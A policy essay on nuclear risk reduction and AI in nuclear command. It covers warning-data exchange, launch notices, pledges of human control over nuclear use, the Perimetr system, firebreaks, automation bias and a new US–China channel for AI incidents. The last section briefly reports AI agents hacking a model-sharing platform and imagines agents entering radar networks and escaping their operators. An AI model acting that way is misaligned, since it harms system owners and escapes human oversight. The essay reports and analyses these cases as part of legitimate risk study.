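The exchange was also to grow in phases, starting with long-range missiles and space rockets, mostly American and Russian, and covering other countries' missiles only in the third phase. A Norwegian research rocket like the one that alarmed Russia in 1995 would probably not have been covered until then.

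The two sides then disagreed over the project's taxes and legal liability. Article 15 barred construction until they had agreed on who would pay for damage. Fox News reported in 2001 that Russia wanted the United States to pay tax on equipment it brought into the country and to accept liability for the construction work. American officials feared that agreeing would set a precedent for other projects. The new Bush administration was also reviewing policy towards Moscow and wanted missile defences that Russia opposed. By June 2001 the building was derelict.

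The disputes went on for years. Aviation Week's *U.S.-Russian missile warning center on hold* quotes Admiral James Ellis as saying that cost-sharing and liability were unresolved. A leaked U.S. State Department cable, *June 25, 2008 U.S.-Russia Joint Data Exchange Center (JDEC) Legal Experts Meeting*, describes lawyers meeting in Moscow, still discussing liability. The centre had still not been set up when the agreement's first ten-year term ended in June 2010.

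Both governments had accepted the exchange of warning data through JDEC, and the known obstacles were money, law and politics, so the case does not prove that states will not share such data. Still, two governments that badly wanted the centre could surely have settled a tax bill on a $7 million project. The Colorado centre avoided these problems because it was temporary and stood on an American base, and it also had a deadline that nobody could postpone.

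Critics at the time disagreed about whether the centre would have worked. Geoffrey Forden of MIT argued that Russian officers would not rely on American data when relations were tense, and that Washington should help Russia repair its own system instead. Steinbruner expected the centre to be modestly helpful in normal times but feared that its limits could create suspicion in a crisis. He thought both sides should be more open, sharing the output of their radars and infrared sensors and the algorithms that turned it into missile tracks.

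That was an early proposal for something close to model disclosure. Steinbruner thought that sharing the algorithms was more likely to improve both systems than to endanger either, and accepted that each side would lose some of its ability to strike first. His case for sharing is harder to defend for machine learning, because a rival could search a copied model for inputs that fool it.

### China, Russia, India and Pakistan

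Other nuclear-armed states have also preferred agreements to exchange notices. China and Russia agreed in 2009 to tell each other about certain launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets, and in 2020 extended the agreement for ten years. China has also accepted a good deal of military transparency on its land borders. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe 1996 and 1997 agreements between China, Russia and three Central Asian states that provide for annual exchanges of data on forces near the border and four inspections a year. China's reluctance to share military information with the United States therefore reflects the relationship between the two countries at least as much as any general preference for secrecy.

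India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests at least three days before a five-day launch window opens. Their 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents borrows heavily from the US–Soviet agreement of 1971. Each country agrees to maintain its safeguards as it thinks necessary, and to report immediately any accident with a nuclear weapon that could spread radiation across the border or create a risk of nuclear war. But the 2007 agreement has no counterpart to Article 3 of the US–Soviet one, so it does not require either country to report an unexplained reading from its warning systems.

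The Indian missile that landed in Pakistan in 2022 exposed further gaps. It was a cruise missile, which the 2005 agreement does not cover, and it carried no nuclear weapon. On a narrow reading, neither agreement obliged India to notify Pakistan.

### US–China calls that went unanswered

The United States and China agreed on a hotline between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defence ministries in 2008. On 1 April 2001, an American surveillance aircraft collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on the island. Each government blamed the other's pilot. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, tried for hours to reach Chinese officials by phone. Analysts usually explain the silence by noting that Chinese officials avoid speaking to a foreign government before their leadership has settled its position.

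China's refusal in February 2023 was more deliberate. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with the Chinese defence minister. The Pentagon said open lines mattered most at moments like this. China's defence ministry declined, saying the United States had attacked a civilian airship and had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

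This stems from a disagreement about what such links are for. American officials see them as a way to make confrontations safer, while Chinese officials suspect that they make it easier for the United States to start confrontations. In a 2023 paper that Gottemoeller and Zhukov quote, China rejected the "hypocritical approach" of creating crises while calling for lower nuclear risks. The suspicion has some basis, since American ships and aircraft patrol near China much more often than Chinese ones patrol near the United States.

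The United States, like China, has withheld contact to show displeasure. It broke off strategic stability talks with Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine (Arms Control Today, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). China broke off nuclear talks with the United States after a single meeting, in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan.

The US–Russian centres kept working through the war in Ukraine, partly because their messages follow an agreed format and no senior official has to approve each contact. Gottemoeller and Zhukov suspect that Chinese officials would find this uncomfortable, because they are not used to routine communication without constant supervision from above. An incident channel is likely to fail when it is needed if it depends on a minister answering the phone.

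### What still operates after New START

New START, the 2010 treaty that capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year. Washington never formally answered, and Russia said it would respect the limits as long as the United States did (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Much of the treaty had already stopped working. Inspections ended during the pandemic, and Russia then refused to resume them (NTI, *The End of New START*). After Putin suspended Russian participation in February 2023, Moscow withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces, and Washington did the same (Fortune, 2023).

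The older agreements were not tied to the treaty's expiry date. In March 2026, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov confirmed that the 1988 launch notices were working, according to RIA Novosti's *Agreement with the US on Missile Launch Notifications Is Working, Ryabkov Says* (2026).

| US–Russian instrument | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Hotline (1963) | No end date |
| Accidents agreement (1971) | Unlimited duration, no known withdrawal |
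| Incidents at sea (1972) | Renews every three years, no known withdrawal |
| Risk reduction centres (1987) | Available to carry the launch notices |
| Launch notices (1988) | Working in March |
| Detargeting (1994) | No known withdrawal, and no way to check |
| Joint Data Exchange Center (2000) | Never opened |
| New START (2010) | Expired in February |

Political contact has been more erratic. On the day the treaty expired, the two militaries agreed to restore a high-level dialogue suspended since 2021, the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports. By October, Ryabkov was saying that arms control contacts were only occasional meetings on the margins of other events (RIA Novosti's *Russia and the US Have No Arms Control Dialogue, Ryabkov Says* (2026)). On 19 November, the American, Chinese and Russian presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue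 on reducing nuclear risks, but set out no steps. Xi Jinping also proposed a crisis communication mechanism among the three countries, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*.

Launch notices would be an obvious place to start, because Russia already exchanges them with both the United States and China. The Deep Cuts Commission's *After the New START treaty* recommends extending these two arrangements to all five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises. Even this may be difficult. In August 2026 the United States and 40 other states called on other countries to give at least a day's notice of long-range missile and space launches, and the Russian foreign ministry rejected the appeal (RT's *Russian Foreign Ministry Calls US Appeal to Give Notice of Missile Launches Untenable* (2026)). Russia already notifies the United States of its ballistic missile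 launches, so it can hardly have been objecting to the practice itself.

### Other explanations for the pattern

Notification arrangements have lasted while arrangements to share warning data have not, which seems to favour rules of conduct. The best evidence is from 2023, when Russia stopped sending data about its forces but kept sending launch notices through the same centre. Relations were equally bad for both exchanges, so hostility alone cannot explain the difference. Moscow could withhold the treaty data to put pressure on Washington over Ukraine. It had less reason to withhold launch notices, because they protect the sender from having a test mistaken for an attack.

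The comparison is weaker evidence about secrecy than it might appear. Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged detailed data on their missiles and bombers for more than a decade, with over 25,000 notifications in all, and they allowed inspectors onto their bases until 2020. They can evidently share sensitive military information, but these data described weapons, and knowing where a missile is based does not help anyone fool the radar used to detect it.

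Launch notices and the rules at sea are also easier to verify than most rules about AI would be. Satellites detect a missile test whether or not anyone has announced it, and a captain can see where another ship's guns are pointing, so a government that breaks these rules will usually be caught. The detargeting agreement is a closer precedent for a ban on autonomous launch, and nobody outside the two militaries knows whether they have kept it.

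Selection also distorts the record, because only signed agreements can count as failed ones. The ambitious risk reduction centres that Nunn and Warner wanted were dropped during negotiation, so they do not appear in it as a failure. JDEC does, because its negotiators signed the agreement before settling the hardest legal questions. There have also been very few attempts to share warning data, and a single failed permanent centre would be unsurprising even if half of such projects succeeded.

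Goodwill explains much about when states sign these agreements. Those of 1971 and 1972 came during détente, those of 1987 and 1988 during Gorbachev's reforms, and detargeting during the brief friendship after the Cold War. Goodwill explains less about which agreements last, since the launch notices have outlasted the political conditions that produced them.

How long an agreement lasts is still a poor measure of its usefulness. The 1971 agreement remains in force, but its most relevant article is not known to have been used. Missile tests are frequent enough to give officials regular practice at announcing them. A serious false warning may come only once a decade, and the people who would have to report it would be busy, embarrassed and unsure what had happened. An incident channel would therefore need regular drills and a standard first message that a duty officer could send without asking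 a minister.

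## State practice: pledges that humans decide on nuclear use

China, France, the United Kingdom and the United States have all said that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly demanded human control over nuclear command systems. None of the four voted in favour, partly because the pledges and the UN text cover different parts of the process from sensor to launch.

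### What each pledge covers

The American pledge started as a minor addition to the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory panel, had recommended restrictions on AI in decisions about nuclear use. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested saying publicly that the United States would not use AI to make such decisions. Pentagon officials thought this an odd promise. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, McGuire recalls that it got into the review almost because the officials had more pressing things to worry about.

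The review committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing decisions by ..." about starting or ending nuclear use. In the same year, the United States, Britain and France made a similar commitment in a working paper for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* quotes both texts. The working paper uses "human control and involvement" instead of "in the loop", and "sovereign decisions" instead of "decisions by the President".

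The word "informing" means these pledges cover early warning, since satellite and radar reports inform the decision, and "executing" means they also cover the officers who transmit and carry out the order. But the pledges apply only to "critical" actions, and each government judges which actions those are. Software that decides whether a heat signature is a missile surely should count, while a tool that tidies up weather reports probably should not.

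The statement by Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 16 November 2024 is much narrower. They affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", without mentioning warning, advice or the transmission of orders. China rarely says anything about its nuclear policy, and Pranay Vaddi, who handled arms control on Biden's National Security Council, says Washington had worked for a couple of years to get a Chinese commitment. He would not call the result an agreement, but counts it as a success that both governments put the same sentence in their accounts of the meeting.

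According to the European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, Congress affirmed as US policy in 2024 that AI must leave intact the principle of "requiring positive human actions" when people carry out the president's decisions. Under this principle, a person must act before the weapons can launch. A system that launched unless an officer pressed a stop button within two minutes would break the principle, though a government could still describe the officer as "involved". The principle does not cover how the president reaches a decision.

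UN General Assembly Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), has the widest scope. The Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, whether or not they contain AI.

| Text | What humans must control | Does it reach warning and advice? | Does it reach the carrying out of orders? |
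|---|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Critical actions "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, if critical | Yes, if critical |
| US–UK–French paper, 2022 | The same for "sovereign decisions" | Yes, if critical | Yes, if critical |
| US law, 2024 | The "execution" of the president's decisions | No | Yes |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | "The decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Not explicitly |
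| Resolution 80/23, 2025 | The whole command system | Yes | Yes |

### The UN vote

Mexico introduced the resolution after consultations that began in July 2025. Mexico told the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, that the text would cost nothing and create no new body. The committee approved the resolution on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

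The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists the nine opponents: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic and six nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea). The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore.

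The resolution is not legally binding, despite the word "demands". It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that their command systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It calls on them to explain how they put those policies into practice and to inform relevant forums voluntarily and "without prejudice to national security".

France explained the Western votes on behalf of all three governments. Its *Explanation of vote* (2025) objects that the resolution "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI, then repeats the 2022 commitment almost word for word. The Trump administration thereby endorsed the broad Biden-era wording, including "informing", in October 2025.

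The complaint about benefits had some merit. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities, and Australia and Switzerland made similar criticisms although they voted in favour. The resolution mentions benefits, but mainly for disarmament, and does not discuss how AI might make false warnings rarer. The three governments that made the pledge may also have had a reason for objecting that they did not give. The pledge lets them decide which actions are critical, while the resolution covers the whole system and asks them to publish how they control it.

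The United States also objected to a resolution that went beyond nuclear weapons. On the same day, the Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 to 5. The United States and Russia voted against it, but Britain and France did not. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the United States had supported a similar text in 2024. This time, the United States told the committee that the resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" for AI.

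Of the states that did not vote for the text, India came closest to supporting its principle. It said that humans would take any decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might improve nuclear command systems and that states should not stigmatise a whole technology. Its statement appears in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic record of the debate. Egypt, which voted in favour, complained that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious to win over the nuclear-weapon states, and that they had still not supported it.

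China's views on publishing nuclear information may help explain its abstention. In the same committee, it opposed passages on nuclear transparency in a Japanese disarmament resolution, arguing that each state should choose its own measures in light of the size of its forces and its security situation. China would object on the same grounds to a request to publish how it keeps humans in control of its command system.

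### Russia's objections

The resolution's preamble notes declarations by China, the United States, France and the United Kingdom, but none by Russia. Russia's published nuclear doctrine reserves the decision to use nuclear weapons for the president. That provision implies human control but does not cover what a machine may do if the president is dead.

Russia opposed the resolution, arguing on 30 October 2025 that separating nuclear AI from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive (UN Transcripts, *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting*, 2025). It said that states with nuclear weapons should be the main participants in such discussions because the subject is so sensitive. It also called the initiative premature because states had not agreed on what "artificial intelligence" or "human control" means, and said that any commitment made without these definitions would be speculative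 and open to different interpretations.

Russia has a point about definitions. India also said states lacked a common understanding of the concepts, and Switzerland complained that the text did not cover what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. American and Chinese specialists brought together by Brookings and Tsinghua University have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms, which is one way to address the problem.

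A rule that no machine may order a launch applies equally to a neural network and a mechanical timer, so it does not need an agreed definition of AI. Governments would have to define what counts as an order, but they could do that without describing any software.

The Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) says that Russia wants substantive discussion of military AI in the relevant international forums. Russia's two votes in December suggest that it wants to choose the forum and the participants.

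### Military-AI summits, the NPT and the five powers

Outside the UN, governments have discussed military AI at a series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The "Blueprint for Action" from the 2024 summit in South Korea repeated the three Western powers' formula, calling it "especially crucial" to maintain human control and involvement, according to the Arms Control Association. The United States endorsed the document, but China, which also attended, did not. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, neither country signed the closing declaration.

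The NPT, which almost every country has joined, offered another forum. Resolution 80/23 called on meetings of treaty members to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control. But Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) reports that the NPT Review Conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, so its members adopted no final text that could have included such a commitment.

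States that reject nuclear weapons have been more willing to make written commitments. At the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 75 of these states called on the nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons fully under human control and warned about adding AI to command systems, according to ETV Bharat (2026), an Indian news outlet. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended the conference.

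That leaves talks among the five powers that the NPT recognises as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2024) found that all five increasingly recognised the implications of bringing AI into nuclear command. It also warned that fear of falling behind could push them to adopt systems before anyone had verified their reliability. In February 2026 a senior American official called bringing arms control to the five "the next logical, natural step", according to an AFP report carried by Space War. At the time, China rejected three-way talks with the United States and Russia as unfair and unrealistic.

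In September, Kimball (2026) wrote in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the nuclear-weapon states had not held sustained discussions on how to turn the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards. By November, the Arms Control Association's journal was reporting consultations among these states. An article in the same issue, *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026), argues that agreements need to turn the principle into such safeguards.

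### What leaders said in November 2026

President Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, quotes him as saying that both sides agree "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

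The new wording goes further than the 2024 statement because it also covers conventional operations. A nuclear strike would count as a major military operation, although Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the quoted remarks. But the wording is weaker in other ways. Someone can be "involved" without controlling the outcome, and a false warning that puts bombers on alert may not count as an operation.

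The evidence for the understanding is also weaker than in 2024, when both governments published the same sentence. Bessent was speaking in a television interview, and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, worded its account differently. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports that Xi called at the talks for AI to remain under human control, while Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. The leaders may well have agreed orally on human involvement, but the 2024 sentence remains the firmer basis for a rule.

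On the same day as the bilateral meeting, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a short, four-point declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. In the last point, the leaders repeat that nobody can win a nuclear war and promise "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI.

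The dialogue could still take it up. The dialogue would treat nuclear risk as a whole and include only states with nuclear weapons, as Russia asked in 2025, so Russia would find it hard to cite its objections to the UN resolution as a reason to keep AI off the agenda. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put Bessent's version in writing.

### What human control could mean

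Engineers usually distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, the system waits for a person to tell it to continue. With a human on the loop, it continues unless a person intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time. The US legal requirement for positive human action clearly means a human in the loop. "Oversight", which the General Assembly used alongside "control", might by itself allow a human on the loop.

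None of the pledges bans AI from early warning. McGuire calls the popular summary "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong and expects AI to be hugely beneficial in warning and detection. On this view, only the decision to use the weapons has to stay with the president. That fits the Biden–Xi sentence better than the review McGuire helped shape, which also promised a human in the loop for critical actions that inform the decision.

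The two readings lead to different rules for a fusion model that combines infrared and radar data. The narrow reading would allow the model to declare an attack on its own, as long as the president decided how to respond. The broad reading would require a person to assess the evidence before the declaration reached the president. That requirement would protect much better against false warnings, but it would take up some of the few minutes available to decide.

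Choosing targets raises a similar problem. Suppose planning software ranks 500 possible strike plans and shows the president the top three. The president makes the decision, but the software has already rejected 497 options, perhaps including the one that would have ended the war soonest. Kimball worries about such shortlists, especially when leaders are under pressure. Unlike the 2024 wording, the 2022 wording applies to this software, because the shortlist informs the president's decision.

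Software might also control a weapon's targeting and detonation after people have launched it. In November 2025 the United States told the First Committee that Russia had just tested Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater vehicle. If a future version could loiter and identify its own target, software would determine where the warhead detonated after a human ordered the launch. Hruby and Miller consider fully autonomous nuclear weapons highly risky, partly because existing software has trouble identifying objects and navigating without satellite signals. A pledge about "use" should specify whether it means launch, detonation or both.

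### The Perimetr test

Perimetr, the Soviet system for retaliating after an attack on the leadership, shows how much these differences matter. Most public information about it comes from former Soviet officers, chiefly Colonel Valery Yarynich, who worked on it. They say it entered service in 1985 and lay dormant in peacetime, but leaders could switch it on in a crisis. It would then check whether sensors had registered nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and whether the links to the General Staff still worked.

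If there had been explosions and communication links had failed, the Soviet Perimetr system would have passed launch authority to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country broadcasting launch orders to the surviving forces. Soviet planners considered a version without a crew but rejected it. In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces said Perimetr still existed, though its present design is secret.

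The table shows how each wording applies to the crewed system, the rejected automatic version, and an imagined modern version in which an AI model signals to the crew that an attack has taken place.

| Wording | Crew checks the evidence and launches | Machine launches after leaders switch it on | Crew launches on an AI model's word |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–UK–French paper | Allowed | Forbidden | Doubtful |
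| US law | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Biden–Xi statement | Allowed | Arguable | Allowed |
| Resolution 80/23 | Allowed | Forbidden | Doubtful |
| Bessent's account | Allowed | Arguable | Allowed |

A government could argue that the automatic version complies with the Biden–Xi wording because humans made the decision several hours earlier, when they switched the machine on. A rule could close this gap by requiring that a person give the launch order after the evidence of an attack has arrived, and that this person be free to refuse. The freedom to refuse matters because a crew with orders to launch whenever two lights turn red adds very little human judgment to the process.

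None of the pledges in the table restricts delegating retaliation to people, though doing so has its own dangers. President Eisenhower, for example, gave some American commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies if they could not reach him.

A strict ban on automatic retaliation would also have a drawback. Yarynich argued that Perimetr made the Soviet Union safer, because leaders who received an uncertain warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack proved real. Without it, they might have felt they had to launch before the missiles landed. His argument also applies to the crewed version, so it does not justify removing the crew. Hruby and Miller recommend that states avoid using AI for automated retaliation altogether.

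### Firebreaks

Kimball suggests that the major nuclear-armed states hold technical talks about building automated firebreaks into their command systems. These firebreaks would stop an AI tool's output from leading to escalation without a separate human step.

The European Leadership Network uses the word more loosely, for any specific measure that prevents the worst results of bringing AI into nuclear operations. It is working with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab on a list of such measures. The three organizations plan to test the measures in tabletop exercises for the United States, then ask experts on other nuclear-armed states whether they would work there. They consider the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but too abstract to prevent every kind of accident.

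In June 1980, a faulty display showed false warnings that sent bomber crews to their aircraft. A firebreak between the display and the alert order would have required an officer to check the sensor data first. Another firebreak could separate planning software from the equipment that writes launch orders, so that a recommended strike plan could never reach a missile base as a valid order.

Such barriers can also delay the response to a real attack. Bombers on the ground are vulnerable, and some may be destroyed during a three-minute check. States with few weapons or poor communications would find this delay harder to accept.

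Firebreaks have an advantage in negotiations because their location is much less sensitive than their design. For example, a government could say that no output of its warning software can change the alert level of its forces unless an officer acts. A rival would learn a rule it could copy, but almost nothing about which inputs cause the software to make errors. The same was true of the coded locks on nuclear weapons that the United States publicised in 1962.

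Kimball would add independent audits and regular reports by military officials on their use of AI in nuclear operations. The reports could be modeled on the firebreak statement. Audits would be harder to negotiate if the auditors were foreign, but a state could use its own cleared reviewers, as in a fail-safe review. Kimball also wants states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation, which would give the people at each firebreak more time to think.

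### Would leaders ever delegate the decision?

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely ever to hand nuclear launch to a machine. It says AI instead increases the danger by fuelling arms races, causing miscalculation and speeding up events while people still make the decisions. War on the Rocks similarly warns that ruling out a machine takeover does little to reduce the risks of unintended launch. If they are right, governments are pledging not to do something they were unlikely to do anyway.

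That is probably true of the United States, which has many missiles on submarines and several ways to transfer presidential authority. It is less certain for a government that expects to lose its leader in the first few minutes. North Korea's 2022 law on its nuclear forces provides for a strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers their command and control. "Automatically" may only mean that officers would follow a standing plan, since the law does not mention a machine. But the law shows that at least one government wants its enemies to believe that killing the leader would not prevent retaliation. The Soviet Union also wanted to ensure that retaliation would follow, and considered removing the crew from Perimetr to do so.

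The rule that humans decide on nuclear use is also easiest to agree on while no state depends on a machine to make that decision. Once a state had built such a machine and reorganised its forces around it, giving it up would feel like disarmament. The pledge may reassure a rival that already fears an automatic launch, even if the fear was groundless.

The current pledges are weak because they do not come from the states with the strongest reason to automate, which are those least sure that they could retaliate after a first strike. North Korea voted against the UN resolution and Pakistan abstained. A rule limited to the United States and China would be useful mainly as a model for other states and as a starting point for stricter rules on warning and advice that could affect US and Chinese behaviour.

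### A promise nobody can check

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* notes that states may have no way to verify that humans control other states' nuclear weapons.

States should have less reason to hide an automatic retaliation system than most weapons, because it can only deter an enemy who knows about it. But the Soviet Union kept Perimetr secret, so other governments cannot count on states to disclose such systems.

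Bayes' rule can also show how much a pledge should reassure a rival. Suppose China thinks there is an 80% chance that the United States keeps humans in control of nuclear use. If the US government would be equally likely to sign a one-sentence pledge whether or not it had secretly automated its forces, its signature should leave China's estimate at 80%.

Now suppose that Washington publishes who must act at each stage of a launch, and lets its officers answer questions about it. An honest government might do this 60% of the time and a dishonest one only 20% of the time, since its officers might contradict each other. Beijing's estimate should then rise to

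(0.8 × 0.6) / (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 92%

If Washington refused, the estimate would fall to about 67%. The percentages are invented, but they show why resolution 80/23's request for published policies could matter more than its demand for human control. They also show that other states will trust an honest state less if it keeps quiet for fear of exposing a weakness.

Even at 92%, Beijing would still need its own second-strike capability. The rule is still worth having as long as a state can keep it without giving up anything it needs, as a state with secure submarines can. A state that would lose its deterrent if its rival cheated may reasonably want more than a pledge.

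### When a person only approves the machine's advice

The most serious criticism of these pledges is that a human can make the decision, as promised, while software determines nearly everything about it. For example, a president with a few minutes to decide might order a nuclear strike after software has identified the attack, estimated the damage and recommended a response. Kimball describes automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement, which researchers have also studied in experiments. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) argues that the main international initiatives do not deal adequately with such decision-support systems.

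The protection a person provides depends on how often they catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a system wrongly recommends retaliation once in ten years. If the human rejects 90% of the mistaken recommendations, one gets through every 100 years on average. If the human rejects only 10%, one gets through about every 11 years. Both arrangements satisfy the Biden–Xi statement, but the second lets through nine times as many mistaken recommendations.

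The officers who recognised the warnings of 1979 and 1983 as false could check the computer's report against direct sensor data or a satellite picture. Even a conscientious officer cannot do this if they see only the finished output of a fusion model.

This is a reason to strengthen the rule rather than abandon it. A government could require that decision-makers see at least one source of warning that has not passed through the AI system. It could also use exercises to train them to reject the system's advice, and always include doing nothing among the options on the screen. Officers could be allowed to cancel an alert without having to prove the machine wrong. A rival would learn little about sensor weaknesses from any of these requirements.

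The 2022 pledge already provides a basis for rules of conduct because it promises human control over critical actions that inform a decision, which the US–China statement does not. Adding "informing" to the US–China statement would commit both governments to keeping people in control before a warning reaches the president, without requiring Beijing to reveal a model or keep AI out of early warning.

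## State practice: channels for AI incidents and false warnings

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. Economic officials negotiated it, and neither government has said it covers nuclear warning systems. A channel for anomalies in AI warning systems would have to work within minutes and remain useful even when the sender might be lying.

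### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The plan came out of a meeting in New York on 20 September between US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng. Bessent said the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. In July, 700 OpenAI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The day after the meeting, Bessent called the proposal an "incident line". According to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*, he wanted the two sides to discuss protocols and agree on the main dangers, such as uncontrollable agents and non-state actors.

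Both governments announced the result at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their texts, which differ slightly:

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | Agreed on "the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next meeting | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
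| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

President Trump prefers to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but kept its own. Read literally, the American term might exclude a small launch-detection model, but that is probably not the intention, since The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that Trump wants the term in all US documents.

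In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as quoted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes the channel as a direct way for either government to notify the other of a serious incident involving its own models. The government most likely to know what had happened would therefore be responsible for reporting it.

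Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the talks includes their reported understanding that humans must be involved in military decisions. Taiwan's United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November. No known public text from that round adds to the September wording.

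### Triggers, staffing and legal status

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a definition of an incident. Stephen Wu, an investor interviewed by AFP, asked in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. EconoTimes also found nothing in public materials about who would staff the channel or what a government should do after an alert.

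Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* carries a statement from China's commerce ministry that the dialogue belongs to the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism, which He and Bessent lead. This suggests that the same offices might run the channel. They would be badly placed to report a false nuclear warning, because a warning officer may know about it within a minute, while a Treasury official might not hear for hours. A trade dispute could also disrupt the channel, and the two countries have extended their trade truce only until about 10 January 2027.

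The channel's legal basis is thin. As the September summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) observed in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. The governments then issued parallel announcements, and China listed the channel as part of an "eight-point consensus". Without a published treaty or memorandum, nobody outside the two governments can identify a duty to send a message, and either side could let the channel lapse without formally withdrawing. But Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails, so a looser arrangement was probably easier to get.

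The wording leaves open whether the channel covers military warning systems. A false report of a nuclear attack is an incident that could threaten national security, but the dangers Bessent has named are mostly civilian or criminal. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told The Straits Times that AI weaponisation could come up at later meetings. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports plans for a separate memorandum on crisis communications between the two militaries. The AI channel therefore probably does not cover nuclear warning at present, although the governments could extend it without changing the published text.

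The channel could still matter for nuclear risk. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. He argues that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. If the infrastructure were a radar network, the victim might suspect that someone was blinding it before a missile strike. The Straits Times lists the lack of private-sector involvement among the channel's weaknesses. This could cause delays, because the company running the agents would probably know about the escape before its government did.

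### A message about a strange warning

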